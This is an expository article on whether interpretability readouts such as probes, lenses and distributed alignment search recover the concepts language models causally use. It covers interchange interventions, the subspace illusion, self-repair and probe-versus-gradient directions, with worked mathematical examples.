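# Whether interpretability readouts recover the concepts models causally use

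## Readable concepts and used concepts

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network has learned and how it produces its outputs. In much of this work, they try to read concepts from the network's internal state, which is the set of numbers it computes between input and output. A concept is any property or value that a person can name, such as "spider", "past tense" or "day of the year". Researchers have become good at this, and can recover a word's part of speech, a sentence's sentiment and much else from a language model's internal state.

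A network may not use a concept that can be read from its internal state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a state can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. It can also hold information that is merely correlated with what the network does use. A correct reading of the state may therefore still give a wrong account of the network's behaviour.

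### Inside a transformer

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants. A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. It first looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token in the text. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block carries information from one token position to another, so information about a subject can reach the position ten words later where the verb is due. The feed-forward block processes each position separately.

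Neither block overwrites anything. Each computes an update and adds it to the vector already there, which makes the vector at a position a running total, the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, its value after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the updates from the attention and feed-forward blocks of layer $k$. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position, and most readouts work on activations.

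The unembedding, at the top of the stack, is a matrix that turns the last activation into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A final function converts the logits into probabilities. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, a token's logit is a sum because the stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear. The logit has one term for each block and one for the starting vector. These terms capture only direct contributions. A block in layer 3 also changes what every later layer receives, and much of its effect may come through those layers.

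### A concept as a direction

A model's activation is a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers. Early work looked for single neurons that represent concepts such as "past tense", but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers now usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction $\phi$ in the space of activations, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the projection $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly the concept is present in activation $h$, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to $h$ shifts the output as if there were more of the concept.

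This uses the same direction for two claims, one about reading the concept (by projection) and one about the model's use of it (by addition). The best direction for reading is not guaranteed to be the best for use.

The hypothesis also has known limits. Networks seem to store more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles, and pushing an activation along one also moves it a little along others. Some concepts lie on curves or surfaces instead of straight lines. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. They add that even if a direction makes a model refuse requests, for example, the model may also encode refusal elsewhere.

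### Ways to read and ways to intervene

Five families of readout come up again and again:

- A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes an activation and gives a value for one concept; researchers train it on labelled examples while the network stays fixed.
- A lens takes an activation and gives a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. The simplest one applies the unembedding early, to a middle layer.
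- An attribution method takes a run of the network and one output of interest, and gives each input token, component or feature a score for its contribution.
- A sparse autoencoder takes an activation and gives a few active features from a large dictionary, which somebody then has to label.
- A written description comes from a language model that takes in an activation and gives sentences about it.

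An intervention does something different. The researcher runs the network up to some point, changes the activation there, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. To ablate a direction $w$, one subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

Steering adds a direction $v$ to the activation $h$, giving $\tilde h = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength and $v$ is often the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. A swap uses two inputs and replaces the part of the second run's activation that carries the concept with the corresponding part from the first. A swap is a more demanding test than ablation because one can predict what the output should become, while ablation shows what the output loses.

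### Decodable and causally used

A concept is decodable from an activation if some readout can recover it. A model causally uses a concept for a given task if changing only the concept's representation changes the output as expected for that concept.

Each clause of the second definition matters. Suppose a model continues "Yesterday she" with "walked". If a researcher swaps the past for the future inside the model and the continuation becomes "will walk", that is the result we would expect if the model uses a concept of tense. If the continuation becomes gibberish, the intervention has broken something, and tense may have had nothing to do with it. The definition includes "for a given task" because the same model may need tense to choose a verb form but not to close a bracket. The condition "and nothing else" is hard to meet in practice, and interventions that fail it can give misleading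 results.

A concept can be readable, used, both, or neither. Grammatical number in a language model is an example of both. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes a 2018 experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues trained a probe to tell whether a verb should be singular or plural, then used the probe's gradients to adjust the model's activations as it ran. The adjustment improved performance on sentences built to test agreement and hardly changed ordinary language modelling performance.

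Belinkov describes an experiment in which a concept was decodable but unused. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the activations.

A model can also use a concept that a given readout misses. For example, the word "photoperiodism" may take several tokens, so a lens that lists single tokens might show only "photo", which could also be the start of "photograph". The model could be relying on photoperiodism without the researcher knowing. Some other readout could in principle recover the concept, because a concept the network uses has to be in the activations in some form. A failed readout is therefore poor evidence that a concept is absent.

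Finally, a concept may be neither readable nor used at some place in a network. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) built a deliberately absurd 128-layer classifier of handwritten digits, with a shortcut around the first half. The network trained, but their probes showed no useful signal passing through the first half, which the shortcut had left unused.

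### Probes and the first doubts about them

Researchers have trained classifiers on networks' internal vectors since about 2015, and Alain and Bengio wrote the classic account of the linear version, known as linear probes. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network without disturbing it. Each probe tested whether information about some factor was present in that part of the model. In ResNet-50, an image classifier with 1,000 categories, probe error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured.

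When probe error falls with depth, the deeper activations hold the categories in a form that a linear classifier can separate more easily. They contain no more information about the image, since no layer can add information that the layer below lacked. Some of the improvement occurs even without training. In a small digit network with random, untrained weights, probe error still dropped from 8% to 2% along the layers, although such a network does not use the digit's identity to classify it.

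According to Belinkov, early work largely assumed that a model uses what a probe finds, and some researchers held that linear probes in particular would identify the features in use. By 2017 Vanmassenhove, Du and Way had reported a mismatch between a probe's performance and that of the translation model it probed. Two years later Hewitt and Liang asked whether probes reflected information in the representation or just learned the task themselves, and devised control tasks to find out. Belinkov traces the deeper problem to the procedure. Researchers train the network and freeze it before training the probe, so nothing ties the probe to the network's later layers.

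In 2021 Elazar and colleagues erased properties such as part of speech from a language model's activations. They found that high probe accuracy for a property did not necessarily mean that erasing it would greatly harm word prediction. Belinkov presents this as contrary to the 2018 agreement experiment. The two results seem to conflict less if we judge whether a model uses a concept relative to a particular task. The 2018 experiment also found only a small effect on general language modelling, and the effect showed up in sentences where grammatical number decides the answer.

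### The same dispute in neuroscience

Neuroscientists were already having this argument about brains. They train linear classifiers on brain scans to tell what a person is seeing. The scans are mostly functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue (voxels). *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) gives the name "decoder's dictum" to the claim that being able to decode information from a pattern of neural activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents it, and argues that this claim is false.

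There is a reasonable argument for the dictum. If neurons pass on information in a code, something downstream must be able to decode it. A downstream neuron plausibly does this by taking a weighted sum of its inputs. A linear classifier also takes a weighted sum, so it can stand in for the brain's own decoder. Ritchie and colleagues dispute the last step because linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning that they exploit whatever difference separates the conditions, including quirks of the measurement. Researchers usually don't know which difference a classifier used.

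Their best evidence comes from two visual areas of the brain. Area V5/MT+ specialises in visual motion, and most of its cells encode the direction of movement, while fewer than half the cells in the primary visual cortex, V1, are sensitive to motion. Yet one study decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+. Ranking the two areas by decodability would therefore wrongly suggest that V1 is the one specialised for motion.

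Decoders can also miss information that is present. Single-cell recordings show that the anterior face patches of the macaque brain strongly represent face identity, but classifiers trained on MRI scans of the same patches could not recover it. The recordings don't establish that the monkey uses this information. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* also reports a simulation in which decimal features of numbers were enough to decode their binary representation, so successful decoding does not establish which scheme a system uses.

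The dispute is about evidence, and hardly anyone in it rejects the definition of representation. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) write that a pattern of activity represents something if its function is to convey that information to downstream regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. Yet Ritchie and colleagues include Kriegeskorte's earlier work among their examples of researchers applying the dictum.

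Only some of the problems with decoding brain scans apply to artificial networks. A linear classifier can still use any information that helps it predict a concept, whether or not the network itself uses that information. But scanner blur is not a problem, since a researcher can record every number in a transformer exactly. The researcher can also alter any of those numbers and rerun the computation, which a neuroscientist can rarely do with a human brain.

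### Harding's three conditions

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding turns these ideas into tests for language models. Harding proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

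A successful probe is enough to meet Harding's information condition. The use condition requires an ablation that makes every plausible probe for the property less certain while leaving probes for other properties roughly unchanged. The model's output must then get worse "in an expected way". Suppose a model is given "the man with the children" and assigns 99% probability to "is" and 1% to "are". If erasing grammatical number changes this to 50% each, the model was using number. If the model instead shifts to 99% "was" and 1% "were", its performance may have suffered, but it still favours the singular verb, so the result is not evidence that it was using number.

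Misrepresentation is meant to explain failures. Suppose a model judges "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and a proposed explanation is that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. Harding's test is to change the activation so that probes classify the word as a noun, while leaving the rest unchanged. If the model then rates the sentence as more likely to be grammatical, the explanation is supported. Information alone could never support such an explanation. *Use and usability* (2026) illustrates this with a person in prism glasses who reaches left for an object on the right. That person's internal state depends on the scene as reliably as anyone else's, so a purely statistical measure would show no error.

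*Representation in large language models* (2025) does not accept all three conditions. It keeps close relatives of the information and use conditions but drops misrepresentation, arguing that representing and misrepresenting do not explain anything on their own. It also objects to tying representation to a particular task, at least in a general theory. Harding leaves room for this sort of disagreement by offering the conditions as building blocks, not as a strict definition. In experiments, fixing the task seems harmless and is probably unavoidable, because an output can only be better or worse relative to some task. The misrepresentation test is also useful in practice, whatever one thinks of the theory, because careless damage to a network often lowers its score but seldom corrects a particular mistake.

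## How causal use is tested, and how far the tests can be trusted

Whether a model uses a concept is a causal question, so researchers check readouts against interventions and usually treat the intervention's result as correct. This is only partly justified, because an intervention can change the output for reasons unrelated to the concept, or leave the output unchanged even though the model uses the concept.

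### Necessity and sufficiency

Suppose some component or direction $Z$ takes the value $z$ in an ordinary run on input $x$, and the researcher sets it to $z'$ instead. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, define the indirect effect of $Z$ as

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(Z = z \mid x) - m(\mathrm{do}(Z = z') \mid x)$$

where $m$ is a measure of the output, such as the logit of the correct token, and "do" marks a value that the researcher has imposed.

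The choice of $z'$ determines what the comparison tests. If $z'$ is zero or an average over many inputs, the experiment is an ablation and tests necessity, or whether the model needs the information to do the task. If $z'$ comes from a run on a different input, the experiment is a swap (many papers call it activation patching) and tests sufficiency. For example, if a researcher takes one component's activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and inserts it into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and the model now answers "Paris", that activation was enough to determine the city. Ablating the same component might not change the answer, because the model may store the fact in two places and need only one. And a component that only keeps activations at a workable scale could be necessary for every task even if it carries no information about cities.

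Both tests need a control, because a large enough change to a network's activations in any direction will alter its output, whatever the direction represents. Researchers therefore need to measure the effect of a random direction too, and the random change must be as large as the one being tested. In GPT-2 Small, an early language model used in many of these experiments, activations have 768 dimensions, so ablating a random direction typically removes a component only about 3% as long as the activation. Ablating a direction chosen for a concept may remove far more. Even a control matched for size only shows that the effect isn't due to the size of the change. The concept's direction might still carry a correlated concept that causes the effect.

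### Interchange interventions

Researchers call a swap an interchange intervention when it exchanges only the part of an activation that supposedly carries one concept. For a single direction $v$ of length 1, with a base run that receives the value and a source run that supplies it, the new activation is

$$\hat h = h_{\text{base}} + (v^\top h_{\text{src}} - v^\top h_{\text{base}})\,v$$

A concept may need several directions. For that case Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give the general formula

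$$\hat h = W^{-1}\big[(I - D)\,W h_{\text{base}} + D\,W h_{\text{src}}\big]$$

Here $W$ is an invertible matrix that re-expresses the activation along new axes, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with ones for the axes that carry the concept and zeros elsewhere. The formula takes the values along those axes from the source and the rest from the base, then converts the result back to the original axes.

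To score the swap, the researcher needs a hypothesis about the algorithm the network follows. The hypothesized algorithm determines which answer the network should give after the swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives that answer.

### Distributed alignment search

Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in 2023 to learn the right axes from the network's behaviour. A small made-up network shows how DAS works.

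The network sees two pairs of shapes and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. We suspect that it works out $L$, whether the left pair matches, and $R$, whether the right pair matches, and then compares them. Write $+1$ for a match and $-1$ for a mismatch, so the answer is "yes" when $L$ and $R$ are equal. Suppose the two hidden units hold

$$h = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}(L + R,\; L - R)$$

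Neither unit holds $L$ by itself. In the base input both pairs match, so $h = (\sqrt 2, 0)$. In the source input neither pair matches, so $h = (-\sqrt 2, 0)$. The correct answer to both is "yes". But if we move only $L$ from source to base, the network should behave as though the left pair mismatched and the right pair matched, and answer "no".

Swapping the first unit gives the state $(-\sqrt 2, 0)$, and the network outputs "yes". Swapping the second changes nothing. Swapping along the diagonal direction $v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}(1, 1)$ gives $(0, -\sqrt 2)$, the state for a mismatched left pair and a matched right pair. The network then outputs "no", which can't have come from either run, since both gave "yes".

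DAS finds the diagonal, so the researcher doesn't have to guess it. The researcher freezes the network, picks a layer and a number of dimensions, and starts from arbitrary axes. For each pair of inputs, the hypothesised algorithm gives the counterfactual answer $c$, the swap produces $\hat h$, and the loss is $-\log p(c \mid x, \hat h)$. Gradient descent then adjusts only the axes until the swaps give the right answers. Finally, the researcher measures accuracy on inputs not used in training.

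One training pair would not be enough, because swapping along the other diagonal, $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}(1, -1)$, which carries $R$, also turns this base's "yes" into "no". The two diagonals can be distinguished with a source in which only the left pair mismatches, because moving its $L$, but not its $R$, should change the answer.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is in one important respect a better guide than a probe to whether a model uses a concept, because its training signal passes through the layers that would use the concept. But DAS is optimised to produce a desired output, so training can settle on any route through those layers that produces it, including one the model doesn't normally use.

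### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that one such route plays little part in the model's normal computation. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number. It takes $x$, computes three hidden units $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second would affect it but is 0 for every input, so the output normally comes entirely from the third.

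With a base of 1 and a source of 5, swapping along $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}(1, 1, 0)$, a direction that leaves out the third unit, changes the hidden state from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output from 1 to 5. Judged by the output, the swap is a complete success. It works because the unread first unit differs between the two inputs, and swapping along this direction moves part of that difference into the idle second unit, which the output does read. Makelov and colleagues call the unread direction causally disconnected and the idle one dormant. Swapping along either one alone leaves the output unchanged.

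They found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. The task was indirect object identification. When Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had earlier traced the mechanism to attention heads, the units that work in parallel inside an attention block. Heads in layers 7 and 8 encode whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this to copy the other name. The feed-forward block in layer 8 sits between these two groups of heads and seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to find a representation of the repeated name's position inside that block, and separately in the residual stream just after it. Most of their scores measure how far a swap closes the gap between the two names' logits. A score above 100% means that the model, on average, prefers the wrong name after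 the swap, as intended.

| What they swapped | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Answers flipped by the DAS direction | 4.2% | 74.8% |

In the feed-forward block, swapping one direction had a sizeable effect, but swapping the whole activation, including that direction, slightly helped the model give its original answer. Most of the single direction's effect depended on a component that the block's output matrix discards. The matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768 and discards at least 2,304 dimensions, so many directions in its input have no effect on its output. When the researchers replaced the block's weights with random ones, they found a direction with a stronger effect.

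The same problem appeared on a factual task in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model. DAS found directions that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect again vanished without the disconnected part. The analysis also helps explain why Hase and colleagues could edit a fact in layers that did not seem to store it. An edit, like a swap, can create a new pathway through a layer.

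### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and see these cases as discoveries about how networks distribute information. Natural differences between inputs often extend into dimensions that the next matrix maps to zero, so a valid direction may also have a disconnected part. Their example is the third unit of the copying network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Without its disconnected part, the swap moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

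This calculation is less damaging than it looks, because it leaves the remaining part of the direction at its shortened length. The interchange formula requires a direction of length 1, and rescaling the remaining part to that length brings the output to 5. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the loss worse, but it does the opposite. The same happens with the illusory direction, because the copying network has a single output, and exchanging everything that output depends on must produce the source's answer. The toy network is therefore too small to show whether the removal test works.

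Wu and colleagues' objections to the GPT-2 experiments are stronger. They see an accuracy of 4% as a failure to find anything, and their own rerun got 4% in the feed-forward block and 70% in the residual stream. They also note that the logit-gap score can reach 50% without any answer changing, for instance if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues defend the score, arguing that several components often share a signal, so one that closes half the gap matters even if it never changes an answer alone. On the factual task, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may mean only "return the source's answer".

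The two groups largely agree that in GPT-2 Small the residual stream carries the name's position and the layer 8 feed-forward block does not, but they disagree about how worrying the 46.7% is. I would not base the argument on removing the disconnected part, since a faithful direction may also have one. The whole-block swap and the random-weights result don't depend on that test, and they are hard to reconcile with the block carrying the name's position in normal operation.

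### Self-repair

The illusion makes an unused representation look used. Ablation can also err in the opposite direction.

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured each layer's importance in two ways as a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family completed factual prompts. First, they applied the unembedding to the layer's output to get its direct contribution to the top answer's logit. Then they ablated the layer, replacing its output with its output on other prompts, and recorded how far the answer's final logit fell. The fall should be at least as large as the direct contribution, because later layers also lose an input. For most prompts and layers it was smaller, and the two measures correlated poorly except in layers near the model's output.

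Later layers partly compensated for the ablated ones. When the researchers ablated the attention block in layer 18, for example, the one in layer 20 contributed much more than before. Some late feed-forward blocks, which normally suppress the leading answer, suppressed it less. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that disables random parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious explanation for this compensation.

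Backups are easy to miss if one ablates components one at a time. GPT-2 Small has eight documented backup heads for the indirect object task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the model's heads by the effect of ablating each alone, and this ranking separated the backups from other heads with a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When it instead ranked heads by how much their importance grew after the three primary heads were removed, the score rose to 0.94.

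It is tempting to imagine a spare part switching on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components were active all along, pulling against the ablated one. They studied true-or-false judgements in four models, where one or two neurons per model accounted for 53 to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. They varied the signal in these core neurons by a dose $\lambda$, with $+1$ for the normal value, $0$ for the midpoint between the true and false versions of a statement, and $-1$ for a complete swap. The contribution of a later component $r$ followed a straight line,

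$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

where $\text{own}_r$ is the part that does not depend on the core neurons. A component with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight, and it resists the verdict less as the core signal weakens. Of 81 later components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the response at two others fairly well, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. The researchers had picked components whose weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

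The amount of signal that ablation removes varies by prompt. Setting a neuron to zero may remove half the signal on one prompt but overshoot on another and produce the opposite verdict.

A single law may not cover every kind of repair. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers removed ten retrieval heads in turn from Pythia-410M, a small open model. Other heads that normally suppress copied words almost stopped doing so, which fits the idea of a counterweight. Backup heads also contributed more, but not when the researchers removed only the retrieval heads' direct input to them, so their response must depend on other routes through the network.

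All this makes it harder to conclude that a model doesn't use a concept when ablating it has little effect. Elazar and colleagues erased properties from a language model, and its word prediction hardly got worse. The model may not have been using those properties, or its later layers may have compensated.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS, as described here, applies only rotations or other linear maps to an activation. The underlying theory, causal abstraction, defines when a network implements an algorithm, and it allows any reversible map between activations and the algorithm's variables, linear or not. Since some concepts may lie on curves, a more flexible map seems like an improvement.

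Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test is uninformative if the map is unrestricted. Under their assumptions, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some map aligns the two. The main assumptions are that each layer keeps different inputs distinct, that some activation at each layer can produce each possible output, and that the network has enough units to match the algorithm's steps. They also assume that the set of possible inputs is countable, which is true of text. If an activation identifies its input, a powerful enough map can compute what the algorithm would do with that input and output an activation that leads to the right output. The map then does the algorithm's computation itself and uses the network's activation only to identify the input.

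The practical results are more striking because they hold even when the network cannot do the task. Sutter and colleagues fitted maps between a simple algorithm for indirect object identification and Pythia models of several sizes. With a flexible map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on randomly initialized models. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer map gave near-perfect interchange intervention accuracy at every stage of training. With a linear map, this accuracy rose roughly as the model's ability to do the task improved.

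A powerful alignment map can learn a task that the network has not. Powerful probes have the same problem, which is why Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks. Sutter and colleagues found that the flexible maps failed when the test sentences contained names absent from training, which makes such names a useful check. A linear map can't be assumed free of this problem either, since it sometimes scored above the model's own accuracy.

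For now, there is a practical case for using only linear maps. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that realises a causal variable non-linearly. However, most searches have used linear tools, which are unlikely to find many counterexamples.

### Activations the network never produces

In the copying network, the illusory swap set the second unit to 2, a value no input produces. Grant and colleagues study this problem in general. An intervention can create an activation outside the range the network ever reaches, and how later layers handle it may reveal little about normal operation.

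Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius $r$. Take one point at the disc's right edge and another at its top, and combine the horizontal coordinate of the first with the vertical coordinate of the second. The result lies $r\sqrt 2$ from the centre, outside the disc, even though both original points were natural. In tests on real models, adding an average difference between classes, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and applying a variant of DAS all shifted the activations by more than natural variation would explain.

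The unnatural part of an activation doesn't affect the output if it lies in dimensions that later layers ignore. But Grant and colleagues also construct a small network in which it has a large effect. Two hidden units detect class A, and a third is inactive for every natural input of class A or B. Adding the average difference between A and B to one of the B activations makes the network answer "A", as intended, but both A-detecting units stay at zero and the third unit produces the whole response. In an extended version of the network, the same intervention gives "A" in some contexts and an unrelated class C in others, so a researcher who tested only the contexts that give "A" would see nothing wrong.

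Grant and colleagues' remedy is to add a second term to the DAS loss, which pulls each altered activation towards the average of natural activations that have the concept values the swap is meant to produce. On synthetic data, training on this term alone cut a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while interchange accuracy stayed above 99%. Across their synthetic experiments, directions learned with less divergence transferred better to new classes. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, adding the term with a small weight reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. Grant and colleagues say that staying close to natural activations reduces the risk of activating a hidden pathway but doesn't eliminate it.

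### Completeness and selectivity

The definition of causal use requires a change to the concept's representation "and nothing else". Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, use two scores to measure how well an intervention meets this requirement. Completeness measures how thoroughly the intervention changed the target concept, and selectivity measures how well it left other concepts unchanged. Both scores rely on validation probes, which the researchers train separately from any probe that guides the intervention.

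Let $\hat P$ be a validation probe's prediction for the target concept after the intervention, and $P^*$ the prediction that a perfect intervention would give. For a swap, with $\delta$ as the total variation distance between two probability distributions, completeness is

$$C = 1 - \delta(\hat P, P^*)$$

Selectivity compares another concept's predictions before and after, $P_j$ and $\hat P_j$:

$$S = 1 - \frac{\delta(\hat P_j, P_j)}{m}$$

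where $m$ is the largest shift possible. Their harmonic mean, $2CS/(C+S)$, is the intervention's reliability. It is low if either score is low, so doing nothing, which is perfectly selective, earns no credit.

The test case was BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. In "the boy with the keys", followed by a missing verb, the intervention should change the number of "boy" and leave the number of "keys" alone. These are some of the scores in BERT's last layer, each at the method's best setting:

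| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Moves the activation across linear probes' boundaries | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Follows the gradient of a non-linear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Removes the directions that linear probes find | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

AlterRep and INLP use the same linear classifiers, but AlterRep sets a concept to its opposite value, while INLP tries to delete it. This difference therefore explains the large gap between their scores. Canby and colleagues suggest that deletion has no natural target, since no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number. INLP's score may then be low partly because the validation probes are applied to activations unlike any they were trained on, which is the problem Grant and colleagues describe.

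The non-linear methods were more reliable than the linear method AlterRep in layers 1 to 9 but less reliable in layers 10 to 12, so evidence for linear representations near the output may not carry over to the middle of a network. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applied the same scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. A newer method, HDMI, achieved perfect completeness and was more reliable than AlterRep and two gradient methods in almost every set of test sentences.

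Using probes to validate an intervention is somewhat circular, because the intervention is meant to check probes. A validation probe can confirm that a concept is no longer decodable in its old form, but BERT may still use the concept along a direction the probe does not use. This concern is eased somewhat by the finding that more reliable interventions generally disrupted BERT's choice of verb more. AlterRep, the most reliable, made BERT choose the wrong form nearly every time at most settings.

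### What a convincing demonstration contains

To show that a model uses a concept, a researcher should predict the output that swapping activations between two runs will produce, ideally one that neither run gives on its own. The swap should produce that output on new inputs, with different names and sentence templates, far more often than a random change of equal size does. If the researcher learned the direction or map used for the swap by training, the same training should fail on an untrained copy of the network. Grant and colleagues also recommend reporting how far the altered activations stray from natural ones and repeating the test in varied contexts. Validation probes can show whether the swap also changed neighbouring concepts.

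Makelov and colleagues recommend making the swap in the residual stream. Everything earlier layers have computed for a token position must pass through it, so none of it can bypass the intervention. They also want evidence beyond the swap's effect on the output. For example, their residual-stream direction for the name's position worked on held-out names and templates, and the heads known to detect the repeated name write to it. They also worked out, without DAS, which direction most affects where the later heads attend. Its cosine similarity with the first direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

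Even this direction is imperfect, because swapping it closed 140.7% of the logit gap, while swapping the entire activation closed only 123.6%. DAS optimizes for the largest change in the logits, so it may have found a direction that overshoots the natural effect.

A claim that a model does not use a concept needs different evidence from a claim that it does. The intervention has to remove all of the concept's information, or the model may still be using what is left. The researcher also has to check whether later layers compensate, for example by ablating likely backups together with the original component.

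## The direction a probe finds and the direction the model reads

A model may still use a concept even if a linear probe predicts that concept almost perfectly and ablating the probe's direction leaves the model's answers unchanged. Self-repair in later layers can explain this result, but a simpler explanation is that the model reads the concept along another direction. The two directions can differ because the direction that best predicts a concept depends on the noise in the activations as well as on the concept.

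### How each direction arises

Take an activation $h$ and a concept value $z$, both shifted so that they average zero. Let $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[hh^\top]$ be the covariance of the activations, which records how much they vary in each direction, and let $c = \mathbb{E}[hz]$ be the covariance of activation and concept. A least-squares probe has the weights $w$ that minimise $\mathbb{E}[(w^\top h - z)^2]$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\Sigma w = c$, so

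$$w = \Sigma^{-1}c$$

If activations varied equally in every direction, the probe would point along $c$, the direction in which the average activation moves when the concept changes. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ shrinks the probe's weights in high-variance directions, enlarges them in low-variance ones, and uses correlations to cancel noise.

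Nothing in this formula refers to the layers above. Suppose those layers compute an output $f(h)$, such as the logit of the right answer, with gradient $g = \nabla f(h)$. Ablating a direction $u$ of length 1 subtracts $(u^\top h)\,u$ from the activation, so to first order the output falls by

$$(u^\top h)(u^\top g)$$

The first factor is how far the activation extends along $u$, and the second is how much the output changes per unit of movement along $u$. A probe can be perfectly accurate even when either factor is close to zero.

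Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) formalize this as a proposition in *When and How Long?*. If activations vary equally in all directions, the most damaging direction to ablate is the leading eigenvector of $\mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$, roughly the direction along which the gradients are largest. The probe's direction matches it only if $\Sigma^{-1}c$ is that eigenvector, and they see no structural reason why it should be. The argument shows that the two directions will usually differ, but not by how much. Training could also make them match, since it rewards a model for making its output depend on whatever helps with the task.

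### A worked example

Let $z$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let $n$ be independent noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. A small network holds the activation $h = (z+n,\; n)$ and outputs $h_1 + h_2$, which equals $z + 2n$. The network uses $z$, because changing $z$ from $-1$ to $+1$ with $n$ fixed raises the output by 2. The two covariances are

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1+\sigma^2 & \sigma^2 \\ \sigma^2 & \sigma^2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad c = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

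and so $w = \Sigma^{-1}c = (1, -1)$. This probe is perfect, since $h_1 - h_2 = z$. The second component carries no information about $z$ by itself, but it contains the same noise as the first, and subtracting it cleans up the reading.

The output's gradient is $(1, 1)$, at right angles to the probe. Ablating the probe's direction therefore has no effect on the output, whereas ablating the difference between the two class means, which lies along $(1, 0)$, removes the concept completely:

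| Direction removed | Activation afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | $(z+n,\; n)$ | $z + 2n$ |
| Probe, $(1,-1)$ | $(z/2+n,\; z/2+n)$ | $z + 2n$ |
| Difference of class means, $(1,0)$ | $(0,\; n)$ | $n$ |

The concept is still present after the first ablation, which removed only one direction. If the noise has variance 1, a newly trained probe would explain a fifth of the variance in $z$. The old probe, however, outputs zero for every input, so a researcher who checked with that probe would think the concept was gone.

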